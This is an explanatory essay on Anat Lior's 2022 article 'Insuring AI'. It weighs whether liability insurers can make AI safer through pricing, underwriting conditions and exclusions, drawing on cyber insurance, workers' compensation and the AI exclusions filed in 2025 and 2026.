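# Anat Lior's "Insuring AI" (2022) and the case for insurers as AI regulators

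## Lior's thesis and the insurance terms behind it

Liability insurance pays what a policyholder owes to others it has harmed. Drivers, doctors and manufacturers buy it, and their insurers have a financial interest in how carefully they behave, because accidents cost the insurers money. Anat Lior is a legal scholar at Drexel University with a doctorate from Yale Law School. In *Insuring AI*, a 2022 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology*, she proposes using insurers' financial interest in preventing accidents to regulate artificial intelligence. She argues that insurers can influence how businesses make and use AI, and that public policy on AI liability is incomplete if it leaves insurers out.

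Insurance scholars use the term "regulation by insurance" for the thesis that insurers, by managing the risks they carry, reduce harm much as a regulator would. Lior asked how the insurance business could change AI, whereas most earlier writing on AI and insurance asked how AI would change the insurance business, for example by making prices more accurate.

### How liability insurance works

Among Lior's examples of AI harm is a robotic security guard that runs over a toddler. Suppose that a shopping centre operates the robot, and that the child's medical care and other losses come to $800,000. (All the figures in this example are hypothetical.)

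Months earlier the centre applied for a liability policy. The insurer asked how many robots patrol the building, at what hours and with what record of injuries. It then decided whether to cover the centre, at what price and on what conditions, which is called underwriting. The price is the premium, say $10,000 a year. The policy has a limit of $500,000, the most the insurer will pay. It also has exclusions, clauses that remove a class of losses from coverage, such as injuries the policyholder inflicts on purpose.

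After the accident, the family sues, and the centre files a claim asking its insurer to cover the cost. If the centre is liable for the full $800,000, the insurer pays $500,000 and the centre owes the other $300,000. A centre with only $100,000 in assets is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages it owes, so the threat of liability does not fully deter it. The insurer may also have reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own large losses.

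Insurance cover for AI losses is "silent" when the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, perhaps because nobody at the insurer considered it when drafting the policy. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that several existing kinds of policy already cover AI liability in this way. Cover is "affirmative" when the policy expressly grants it for stated AI losses.

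Liability law determines whether the centre owes the family anything. Under a negligence rule, the family must show that the centre failed to take reasonable care, for instance by ignoring warnings that the sensors missed small children. That can be hard to show when no one can explain why the software did not stop the robot. Under strict liability, the centre owes compensation without proof of fault. The choice of rule also affects how much the centre will use its robots. Under negligence, a centre that takes reasonable care pays nothing, however many hours the robots patrol. Under strict liability, it pays for every injury they cause, so it has reason to ask whether extra patrols are worth running. A third option, a no-fault scheme, compensates the victim without assigning blame. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) contrasts this "net" with the "stick" of ordinary lawsuits.

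Insurance weakens some of the centre's reasons for caution. Suppose a better sensor would cost $3,000 a year and prevent injuries that cost $5,000 a year on average. Without insurance, the centre would buy it and save an average of $2,000 a year. With insurance at a fixed premium, the $5,000 saving would go to the insurer, and the centre would have no financial reason to buy the sensor. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else pays for the loss. Lior (2023) recounts in *Innovating Liability* that American lawyers regarded liability insurance as contrary to public policy for much of the nineteenth century because of moral hazard.

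The insurer can remedy this by taking $4,000 off the premium of any centre that installs the sensor. The centre and the insurer then each gain $1,000, and fewer children get hurt. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) calls it a "net regulatory effect" when insurers' efforts to reduce harm outweigh the moral hazard that cover creates. Lior's thesis depends on this effect, which the discount produces only if the insurer knows that the sensor works and can check that the centre has installed it.

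Insurers' ignorance about their customers causes a separate problem. Suppose a careful centre's robots cause $2,000 of harm in an average year and a careless centre's cause $18,000. An insurer that cannot tell the two apart has to charge each at least the average, $10,000. The careful centre may well decline, leaving the insurer with a customer who pays $10,000 and costs it $18,000. This is adverse selection, in which the riskiest applicants tend to buy the most cover because the insurer cannot distinguish them from the rest. Lior makes the same point with a reckless driver and a good one, and notes that empirical studies have not found the worst case, in which the whole market collapses. The problem may be worse for AI than for driving, since insurers often cannot see which models their customers run or for what purpose. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow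 Innovation and Adoption* traces the market's other failures to this difficulty.

### The argument

With these terms in hand, the case that Lior (2022) makes comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI will injure people and damage property, and businesses cannot prevent every such accident by adjusting what they do.
2. Businesses that expect lawsuits over these accidents will buy liability insurance, either because courts impose strict liability or because the businesses fear that courts will.
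3. Existing policies can absorb the new risk with some adjustment, because AI mostly takes over activities that insurers already cover.
4. Insurers that carry the risk will demand safety measures as a condition of cover, and businesses will change their conduct to keep it.
5. Policy on AI liability must therefore include insurance as a means of regulation.

Few people would dispute that some AI accidents will happen whatever businesses do. How much insurers change businesses' conduct is an empirical question with its own large literature. This section looks more closely at the steps in Lior's argument about buying insurance and about existing policies, because her preference among the possible schemes depends on them.

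Lior thinks it is "unavoidable" that nearly every business with substantial contact with the public will end up with liability insurance. In a follow-up article, she makes a large exception for companies such as Google, IBM and Meta. She expects them to go without liability policies unless regulators require them to buy, since they can pay for accidents out of their own funds. BP did so after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. A judgment-proof start-up also has little reason to buy a policy, because it has few assets to protect. Insurers should therefore find their readiest customers among the firms in between, which have assets to lose but could not absorb a large judgment. This group includes many businesses that use AI but excludes some of the companies with the most control over how it is built.

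Lior bases her claim about existing policies on what she calls AI's "substitution effect": AI takes over work that people already do, such as guarding property or driving lorries. In the 2022 article, she infers that insurance practice already covers most of the activities that AI will eventually perform. Insurers would only need to adjust the policies that businesses hold now, rather than create a special AI policy.

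This claim has two parts, one about policy wording and one about price. A policy against injuries on the centre's premises may be worded so that it covers the injury whether a guard or a robot knocked the child down. On price, Lior wrote in 2023 that insurers can use their years of claims records for guards, drivers and doctors as a baseline for AI until they have collected records of AI accidents. She expects early adopters to pay high premiums, which should fall as the data improve.

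Lior could be right about the wording and still wrong about the pricing. She acknowledges the objection that records from before automation may be obsolete, and answers that AI should be safer than what it replaces, because otherwise there would be no reason to put a self-driving car on the road. At best, an insurer could conclude from this that premiums should fall, but not by how much. People also automate for reasons other than safety. A shopping centre might choose a robot over a guard because it is cheaper. A thousand robots with the same software can also make the same mistake in the same week, unlike human guards, who make their mistakes separately. Lior grants that AI systems running on common technology carry a greater risk of such accumulated losses, but she still expects most AI accidents to resemble car crashes and workplace injuries. She sets apart only the "singularity", AI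 at or beyond human ability across many fields.

### Six earlier schemes and the UK route

The 2022 article reviews six existing suggestions for insuring AI, four of them about vehicles. Lior describes the same suggestions in the follow-up, though the European one appears only in a footnote.

The oldest is the "Turing Registry", which Curtis Karnow proposed in 1996. He thought the behaviour of AI programs was uncertain but no less insurable than the risks insurers take on every day. Programmers would have to obtain a certificate and pay a premium before distributing a program, and only registered programs would be covered. The makers of AI, rather than its users, would have to insure it.

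In-house insurance also starts with the manufacturer, but the manufacturer provides it voluntarily. Volvo's chief executive announced that the company would accept all liability for accidents its cars cause while driving themselves, and Tesla sells insurance for its own vehicles. A manufacturer could go further and include a policy with each car it sells.

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose replacing lawsuits over self-driving cars with "manufacturer enterprise responsibility". Once a quarter of all registered vehicles were highly automated, their manufacturers would finance a fund that paid for bodily injuries automatically, up to a set amount. Victims would have no other claim in tort, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. Owners who injured themselves through their own negligence would get nothing from the fund, and conventional policies would still cover property damage.

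Carrie Schroll's national insurance fund would likewise abolish liability for self-driving accidents, but it would raise its money from taxes on riders, car-sharing companies and manufacturers in proportion to how much each benefits from the vehicles. Because the tax would depend on benefit rather than risk, a manufacturer would pay the same amount however safe its cars were. The fund would therefore compensate victims without giving anyone the price signal on which Lior's thesis depends.

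In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament suggested extending compulsory insurance beyond cars to specific categories of robots, combined with a compensation fund. Faure and Li (2022) report that the Parliament has also described compulsory liability insurance as desirable for particular operators of AI.

The sixth scheme was already law when Lior wrote: the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 extended compulsory motor insurance to automated vehicles. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the damage; if the vehicle is uninsured, its owner is liable. In most American states, by contrast, crash victims are expected to seek compensation from a negligent driver, or from the manufacturer under product liability law if the vehicle malfunctioned, according to *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a guide by the law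 firm Covington. The guide adds that the idea of driver "fault" doesn't account for decisions made by software.

Lior sides with the UK, mainly because regulators and insurers lack the knowledge and resources to design a new scheme before AI becomes a larger part of commercial life. Insurers already know how to run the motor system, and in her view they have a long record of absorbing new technologies. She also relies on the substitution effect, since a legislature that extends motor insurance to self-driving cars is covering the same journeys on the same roads.

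Cars are a favourable case, however, because the UK already had a compulsory insurance scheme to extend. Another of Lior's examples of AI harm is a chatbot that slanders someone online, and there is no compulsory chatbot insurance to extend. The UK approach also starts from the vehicle's own policy, whereas Lior would put the main burden of buying insurance, at least at first, on manufacturers and distributors, because they can make the product safer. An insurer can ask a car's owner to install updates but not to rewrite the driving software, so its influence over the design depends on whether it can recover its losses from the manufacturer.

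### Compulsion and strict liability

Lior qualifies her thesis in ways that are in tension with one another. She calls for extending existing mandatory compensation schemes to AI activities, but writes that she "does not support enforcing a comprehensive mandatory insurance compensation scheme" for businesses that make and use AI. She says that she "does not take a position on the appropriate liability regime for AI", but also says that strict liability would best ensure that insurers can regulate these businesses.

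The statements about compulsory insurance are compatible. Where legislators already require insurance, as they do for motorists, the requirement would continue when AI takes over the activity. Elsewhere, businesses would still decide whether to insure. Lior maintains this position in 2023, saying that she is not calling for mandatory insurance of emerging technologies, but that regulators have a strong interest in requiring it where the market fails.

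Lior uses "coercive insurance" and "no-fault accident compensation schemes" as names for the same thing, but a duty to buy insurance is separate from a right to compensation without proof of fault. Massachusetts made car owners carry liability insurance in 1927, decades before Robert Keeton and Jeffrey O'Connell proposed a no-fault policy for car accidents in 1965. This matters because Lior also says, correctly, that liability insurance requires liability rules, since businesses would otherwise have no reason to buy it. A pure no-fault fund like Schroll's removes those rules. The UK Act keeps a version of them. The victim need not prove that a driver was careless, but a particular insurer owes the money and can price the risk. For that insurer, the result is close to strict liability. Lior's position is consistent if this is the kind of scheme she means by "no-fault".

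Lior's neutrality on liability is harder to maintain. Strictly, she claims only that if legislators want insurers to have influence, strict liability will give insurers the most. But her article argues for wanting insurers to have influence, so a reader who accepts it has a reason to favour strict liability. She leaves open whether other considerations, such as cost, outweigh that reason. According to *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, strict liability would make businesses insure on a large scale against injuries that victims' own health policies already cover, and consumers would pay for the duplication through higher prices. Someone could accept everything Lior says about insurers and still prefer negligence because of this cost. Under negligence, businesses outside the compulsory schemes would face fewer judgments and have less reason to buy the policies through which insurers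 are supposed to govern them.

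## How insurers can make AI users and developers more careful

Lior (2022) expects insured businesses to adopt the safety measures that insurers demand and to adjust how much they use AI so that they can pay for the accidents that still happen. In a 2023 presentation of the article, Lior listed eight tools that insurers can use to bring about these changes. The tools overlap with the seven categories of liability insurers' methods in Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (2013). Each tool requires the insurer to observe something about its customers, and AI makes several of these things hard to observe.

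### The insurer's tools

Risk-based pricing means charging more to customers who are likely to cause more harm. To price cover for the shopping centre's robots, the insurer must observe something correlated with accidents, such as the hours of patrol, the size of the crowds or the number of past injuries. Underwriting conditions are requirements that the centre must meet to get a policy, for instance that a guard can stop any robot remotely. Setting a condition takes less knowledge than setting a price, because the insurer has to know that the remote stop is worth having but not how many accidents it prevents. It must still check that the centre has installed the device and keeps it working.

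Contract design divides each loss between the insurer and the customer. A deductible leaves the first part of a loss with the centre, and an exclusion might remove cover for injuries caused by robots with out-of-date software. To apply these terms, the insurer must be able to establish the size and cause of a loss. Claims management requires the same facts. The insurer investigates the accident, settles or fights the lawsuit, and may refuse to pay if the centre broke the terms of the policy. It therefore needs logs of what the robot did and who was supervising it.

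Loss-prevention services are the advice and inspections an insurer provides during the policy term. To provide them, the insurer's engineers must be able to see the insured robots at work and know which faults to look for.

Insurers can also try to make a whole industry safer. They write private safety codes. Property insurers, for example, paid to develop standards for electrical equipment. They also fund research and education, and American car insurers set up an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Insurers engage with public regulation too, for example by lobbying for a law requiring airbags. All of this requires evidence from many customers about which precautions work.

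### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a firm's AI system has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. The expected loss is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $30,000 a year would halve the chance to 1% and reduce the expected loss by $50,000, so it is worth having. Whether the firm buys it depends on who pays for the loss. The table assumes premiums equal expected losses, with nothing added for the insurer's expenses and profit.

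| The firm's position | Average yearly cost without the safeguard | Average yearly cost with the safeguard | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, can pay $5 million | $100,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, has only $1 million | $20,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Insured at a flat premium | $100,000 | $130,000 | No |
| Insured at a premium that reflects the safeguard | $100,000 | $80,000 | Yes |

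A flat premium makes the firm with $5 million less careful, and a premium that reflects the safeguard only restores its original level of care. An accurately priced policy would lead the judgment-proof firm to buy a safeguard it would otherwise skip. But that firm would have to spend $80,000 a year to avoid an average loss of $20,000, so it has little reason to insure unless someone requires it to.

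A deductible is a weak substitute for accurate pricing here. If the firm paid a flat premium and the first $500,000 of any loss, the safeguard would save it only $5,000 a year on average. The safeguard produces a net gain of $20,000, so the insurer must also spend less than that on inspection for any benefit to remain.

To offer the right discount, the insurer has to learn that the safeguard halves the risk, normally from claims. If it covered 1,000 of these firms and half had the safeguard, in an average year it would receive ten claims from the unprotected firms and five from the protected ones, a gap that could easily be luck. After five years the totals would be around 50 and 25, which would be hard to put down to chance. The insurer could then lower the premium for protected firms, and more firms would install the safeguard.

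This feedback works only if the insurer knows which firms had the safeguard running when their accidents happened. The firms' systems also have to stay similar enough for five years that old claims help predict new ones, but few businesses will still be using the same AI model by then.

### The dispute over regulation by insurance

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that private insurers are, in various areas, better than the government at collecting and using the information needed to regulate safety. Regulators need this information to set standards, check conduct and decide on remedies. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they add that governments do not pay regulators according to performance. But an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk.

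Insurers also earn their income from risk, which casts some doubt on their motives. Nobody would buy fire insurance in a world without fires, as Lior (2025) remarks in *E/Insuring the AI Age*, a study based on interviews with insurers, brokers and AI companies. (The research department of Willis Towers Watson, an insurance broker, supported the study.) She suggests that insurers might even come to resist AI that makes the world safer, though this did not seem to be affecting their decisions about AI cover. An individual insurer still has good reasons to prevent accidents. Once it has sold a policy, it saves money on every claim it prevents, and an insurer with safer customers can charge less than its rivals.

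Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue the opposite in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They say most of insurers' efforts against moral hazard only limit the damage that insurance itself does, as with the firm in the example that could have paid the $5 million. Trout reports that they also doubt competing insurers will invest much in prevention. If an insurer spends money teaching its customers to avoid accidents, a rival can lure those safer customers away with a lower premium.

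Trout cites a car insurance study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them, in return for a possible discount, became 30% safer. He cites another that found strong evidence of moral hazard when drivers take out insurance. The two findings are compatible, because monitoring can make insured drivers safer than other insured drivers without making them safer than they would have been uninsured. The thesis of regulation by insurance is about whether people are more careful with insurance than without it.

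### When insurers reduce harm overall

Trout's model is meant to show when that comparison favours insurance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, so he has a professional interest in the answer. He says that he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it.

The model starts with how careful firms are without insurance. If they already take the right amount of care, moral hazard can only make things worse, so insurers can help only where something has distorted the firms' incentives. A firm may be judgment-proof, it may expect the government to rescue it after a disaster, or its founders may be overconfident about dangers they have never experienced. Competition can also discourage safety research, because the company that pays for the research shares the benefits with its rivals. Trout finds the least room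 for improvement where the victims are the firm's own customers, because customers who can judge a product's safety will avoid dangerous products anyway.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, so whether it reduces risk overall depends on how hard the insurer works to prevent losses. Trout expects insurers to try hardest with large commercial customers, which can supply good information and pay enough in premiums to justify an inspection. Insurance insiders told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. He also expects more effort from insurers that specialise in one industry, and less when injuries take decades to appear, as with asbestos, because the insured firm may no longer exist by the time its premium should have gone up. The studies he reviews suggest that pollution insurance sometimes increases small, frequent discharges but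 reduces catastrophic ones, such as leaks from storage tanks.

A liability insurer can also cut its costs without preventing any harm, by helping customers avoid being held liable. Trout considers this the worst way regulation by insurance can fail, and thinks it is more likely under negligence, where liability depends on evidence of carelessness. Courts applying negligence tend to compare a firm with the rest of its industry, so insurers have reason to bring the worst firms up to the usual standard but less reason to raise that standard. This supports Lior's view that strict liability would give insurers the most useful influence.

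Trout's model is qualitative and does not estimate how large the effects are, so it can identify promising cases but cannot show that insurance has made any particular industry safer.

### The experience of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, then require those measures or reward them with discounts. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that the market grew but did little to improve security.

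They trace the failure partly to missing data. Companies had to report breaches of personal information, but they could keep most other incidents quiet, and many did, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods, so past incidents were a poor guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020 insurers received an unforeseen surge of claims for ransomware, attacks in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

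Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers that checked more thoroughly risked losing customers to less demanding competitors. Most therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before, like the firm with the flat premium in the example.

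Even insurers' own claims files can lack the most useful facts. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation of an incident, and these lawyers sometimes do not want a record of which safeguards were in place, because the victims could use it in court. Leaving this out reduces the customer's liability, but it also deprives the insurer of the evidence it needs to reward good safeguards.

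All this is strong evidence that the mechanism Lior relies on can fail. It is weaker evidence about the net effect, since companies might have been even less secure without insurers' requirements. Comparing similar insured and uninsured companies would be a better test of the net effect.

### Trout's replies

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) answers that cyber insurers have begun to solve these problems. Besides using annual questionnaires, they now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from the cloud companies that host them. They have also come to agree on certain required controls, such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for attacks. Trout infers that AI insurers could likewise require a minimum standard before they know how to price each safeguard.

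This is a good reply to the complaint about questionnaires, though scanning works best for faults that a computer can recognise from outside. A bank employee who accepts an AI system's recommendations without reading them is harder to detect this way. Insurers also need evidence about which controls to require. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 97% of the companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application had no access controls for their AI systems. Access controls are therefore an obvious candidate for a requirement, but an insurer would also want to know how many companies without a breach lacked them.

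Trout also defends crude premiums. If an insurer bases the premium on a company's size and how widely it deploys AI, the premium will rise as the company deploys more. The company then has a reason to limit its use of AI, even if it gets no credit for using it carefully. In Lior's terms, crude premiums would still influence how much businesses use AI, but would lose much of their influence on how safely businesses use it. The tax in Carrie Schroll's proposed fund has the same weakness.

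Premiums may also do little to restrain use. Trout's article gives typical cyber premiums as 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, or $2,500 to $25,000 a year for $5 million of cover. Few companies would cancel a profitable deployment over that amount. Trout notes that cyber insurance has generally been profitable, with claims taking only 32.4% of premiums in 2017 despite two major attacks that year, and he attributes the later losses to the pandemic. But insurers can stay profitable by excluding the worst risks and raising prices for everyone, whether or not their customers become more secure.

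The most encouraging precedent in "Insuring AI" is workers' compensation. American law made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces. Injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Insurers may well deserve some of the credit, but machinery was improving for other reasons, and unions and government inspectors were also pressing for safer workplaces. Liability alone could also have reduced injuries, since an employer that paid for injuries itself would have had the same reason to prevent them. Comparing insured employers with those that paid their own claims would help separate the effect of insurance from that of liability. Factory injuries were also frequent and hard to hide, which made them easier to learn from than most AI failures.

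### Can insurers measure AI risk?

Lior's presentation named two obstacles to insuring AI, the lack of data and the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can fully explain why an AI system produces a given output. The black box problem is a bigger obstacle to settling claims than to setting prices. Car insurers cannot explain why a particular driver fails to brake, but they can set prices by counting how often similar drivers crash. This method requires a fairly steady failure rate, and AI developers can change that rate with every new model. After an accident, the insurer must decide whether the software, its user or an outside attacker caused the loss, which is harder when nobody can explain the software's output. Schwarcz and Wolff note that if a hacker uses AI to write malicious code, the victim and its insurer may never find out that AI was involved.

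Trout thinks complaints about missing data are overdone, since every new risk begins without a record of losses. Insurers can cheaply attack a live AI system and count its failures, a practice known as red-teaming, whereas they could not stage accidents at the first nuclear plants. They also already know what a copyright lawsuit or a public relations scandal costs.

George Lewin-Smith and Mark Titmarsh, two founders of Testudo, another AI insurance start-up, are more sceptical of testing. They told Lior in a June 2024 interview that audits oversimplify how a complex system works and that evaluations do little to predict whether a company will be sued. They called this a "green lumber problem", in which people mistake a visible detail for the thing that matters. Lior gives no figures to support their claim, and models have changed a great deal since 2024.

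The two positions concern different quantities. Suppose a test finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 10,000. To estimate claims, an insurer also needs to know how many people will ask for such advice, how many will follow it and be hurt, and how many of those will sue and win. These numbers may vary so much between companies that the test result does little to predict which company will be sued. But halving the rate of dangerous answers at any one company should still reduce the number of people hurt. Testing could therefore justify requiring a safeguard, even if it is a poor basis for charging companies different premiums.

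Lior reports that insurers are building databases of lawsuits, a growing source of data. But an insurer that learns mainly from lawsuits will learn what gets companies sued. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, for example, shows how much using pirated books can cost, but not how often a model gives dangerous advice. In May 2026, Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* still described insurers as lacking the reliable data on AI incidents needed to predict large losses.

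### Reporting laws

Trout and his critics agree that governments should require companies to disclose more. The history of cyber insurance supports this view. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to notify people whose personal data had been stolen, and other states followed. Insurers began by covering data breaches, largely because these laws had produced some data about them. Disclosure also makes it harder for lawyers to hide an incident, so prevention becomes the better way for an insurer to save money.

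The federal government did not pass a broader law on reporting cyber incidents, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it could have acted twenty years earlier if it had not expected insurers to collect the data, and they want AI policy to avoid the same delay. They welcome California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI companies to report their technology's risks and their safeguards against them. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

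These measures focus on large developers, but many of the businesses Lior hopes to influence only use AI. A developer's reports could help an insurer judge a model, but not how a shopping centre supervises its robots. For that, the insurer would need reports of ordinary accidents, including minor ones, along with the hours the robots had worked and the safeguards running at the time.

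## Whether ordinary liability policies will cover AI

Lior's thesis holds only if businesses buy liability insurance and insurers cover AI under those policies. An insurer has no influence over a business that never buys a policy, and little reason to inspect a robot whose accidents it doesn't cover.

### Liability and the demand for cover

How much cover a business wants depends partly on when the law would hold it liable. Strict liability gives even a careful company a reason to insure. Under negligence, a careful company has less reason to insure, but it may still buy a policy because employees make mistakes, courts can misjudge precautions, and a lawsuit costs money to defend even if the company wins.

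These reasons are weaker if victims cannot prove their cases. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Lior describes two obstacles. Courts hold people liable for harms they should have foreseen, and it is hard to say which of AI's harms are foreseeable. The victim must also establish a legal link between the wrongdoer and the harm. If these obstacles defeat most claims, few customers will buy insurance to cover negligence.

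Many scholars would respond by making companies that sell AI strictly liable. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that this could cost the public more than it saves. In an invented example, AI injuries cost an average of $10 a year per customer, and customers' health insurance already pays $7 of it. A strictly liable seller must insure against the full $10 and raise its prices accordingly. Customers then pay twice to insure against the same $7 of losses, through their health premiums and through the price of the product. Geistfeld grants that strict liability might make AI safer, but customers still lose if the added safety is worth less than the extra cost of insurance.

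The duplication would shrink if health insurers reclaimed their $7 from the seller's insurer and cut their own premiums, although this would add legal fees. The duplication also matters less for harms that few victims insure against, such as being wrongly rejected for a job by hiring software. Geistfeld's objection is therefore strongest for bodily injury. It gives no reason to doubt Lior's prediction about demand, because the duplication arises only if sellers buy more insurance.

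The cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though there were few to begin with, according to Testudo figures reported by CSIS. Henson (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* that the growth of AI litigation makes demand for new kinds of liability cover inevitable.

A law that frightens businesses into buying insurance can also deter insurers from selling it. In Lior's interview study in the Connecticut Insurance Law Journal (2025), an underwriting manager at a large cyber insurer describes checking whether a new law allows government fines, private lawsuits and fixed damages. Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints, allows private lawsuits for fixed damages and has led to many significant claims. Insurers can respond to such laws by charging more or excluding whole industries.

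Some companies buy insurance because business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers that cannot prove they are insured. Matt Gaschel, who manages insurance at Amazon, told Lior he expects the company will eventually buy only the cover its contracts require. This fits the exception Lior had already made for the largest companies, but that exception has limits, since OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks.

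### One chatbot error under three policies

Suppose a chatbot on an accounting firm's website gives a client the wrong deadline for a tax payment. The client incurs a $40,000 penalty and sues the firm. The firm has three insurance policies, none of which mentions AI.

General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage and a few other harms, such as libel. It would probably not pay here, because the client has lost only money. It might pay if the chatbot had falsely accused a rival accountant of fraud.

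Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in a professional's work, including bad advice, so it is the policy most likely to pay. If an accounting firm's AI gave a client the wrong date, the client would have much the same claim as if a junior accountant had made the mistake. The insurer might still argue that an answer no accountant had read was not a professional service. Lior thinks some insurers may exclude AI from these policies as professionals stop checking its work.

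Cyber insurance mainly covers hacking, ransomware and leaks of personal data, so it may not cover losses caused by a chatbot's wrong answer. Some cyber policies also cover the failure of a technology product, but Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has warned that a one-off incident may not count as a failure. A chatbot that gets one answer in 10,000 wrong may be working about as well as its maker intended.

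The firm is therefore probably covered, though by only one of its three policies. This supports Lior's substitution effect, at least as far as policy wording goes, but it is a problem for the rest of her thesis. An insurer that has never asked about chatbots has not charged for them or set conditions on their use. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Such silent cover may compensate the client, but it gives the firm no reason to check the chatbot's answers.

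### What the industry told Lior

Lior interviewed people between June 2024 and February 2025, mostly in the US and the UK. Most thought existing policies would be enough for the foreseeable future. Lauren Finnis of the broker WTW said AI was so hard to define that writing it into or out of existing cover would be "terribly challenging". A colleague of Finnis's said a company's liability is the same whether a person or an AI does the work, which is close to Lior's reasoning in 2022. Amazon had not yet come across any significant AI exclusions, and the software company UiPath had found none in its liability policies. Neither saw much reason to buy a separate AI policy, though UiPath's risk director complained of "grey areas".

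The start-ups that sell AI policies disagreed. Lior, who discloses that she is a consultant for Testudo, attributes the disagreement partly to each group's commercial incentives. Her examples of gaps in coverage include a 2023 incident in which Samsung employees pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. A traditional cyber policy pays when customers sue over leaked personal data, but Samsung had leaked its own secrets, so such a policy might not have covered its loss.

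Lior asked the insurers whether they saw themselves as "quasi-regulators", bodies that enforce rules without legal authority. Some disliked the term because they advise customers rather than regulate them. All the insurers said it was important to teach customers about AI's risks. But Daniel Woods of the cyber insurer Coalition said insurers mostly nudge customers towards generic practices and do not yet reward specific techniques. Lior concludes that the insurers' tools are "too obscure to be deemed useful at the moment". She adds that when insurers compete hard for business, a customer can avoid difficult questions by switching insurers.

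Lior's position has moved somewhat since 2022, when she saw no need for a special AI policy. She now warns that relying on silent cover can "backfire", and she expects AI policies to be a "game changer" for some businesses, especially small and medium-sized ones. She still believes that insurers will make AI safer, but only after they have seen more claims.

### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Lior's interviewees generally expected insurers not to exclude AI from their policies until claims gave them a reason to. Within months of the study's publication, AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US state regulators to let them exclude AI losses. Berkley's wording bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including in any product or service that incorporates it.

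In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which publishes policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, made three standard AI exclusions available. One removes coverage for generative AI from general liability policies. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, most of them using these templates. In April, the technology news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests. By July, the Insurance Services Office was working on further exclusions for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

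Under Berkley's wording, the accounting firm would lose cover for the chatbot's mistake. It might even lose cover for an accountant's mistake if the client's lawyers alleged that AI had contributed. CSIS considers this excessive. A well-advised client would try not to mention AI, since an insurer is usually better able to pay than a small firm. But the client could not always avoid mentioning it, especially when the chatbot's answer was the main evidence.

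Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, so the number of filings does not show how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, for example, has said that it has no current plans to use its own. In July 2026, AIUC and co-authors from insurers and AI developers estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced. AIUC benefits from drawing attention to this problem because it sells an alternative to silent cover. Still, the estimate suggests that insurers had won approval for exclusions faster than they were applying them. In September, CSIS still said that the next round of renewals could be the first in which exclusions were the norm.

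### Policies written for AI

A smaller group of insurers sells affirmative cover. The table gives the main terms that Lior and CSIS report.

| Insurer | What it covers | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Losses when an AI system performs worse than promised; one version adds lawsuits by third parties | Munich Re and the customer agree on a performance threshold |
| HSB, owned by Munich Re | The performance of WINT's AI for detecting water leaks, alongside property cover | Tied to WINT's technology |
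| Armilla | Underperformance, false outputs and regulatory violations | Armilla tests the product first; up to $25 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | For medium-sized and large companies; covers claims made during the policy period |
| AIUC | Losses involving AI agents | Certification to the AIUC-1 standard; up to $50 million |

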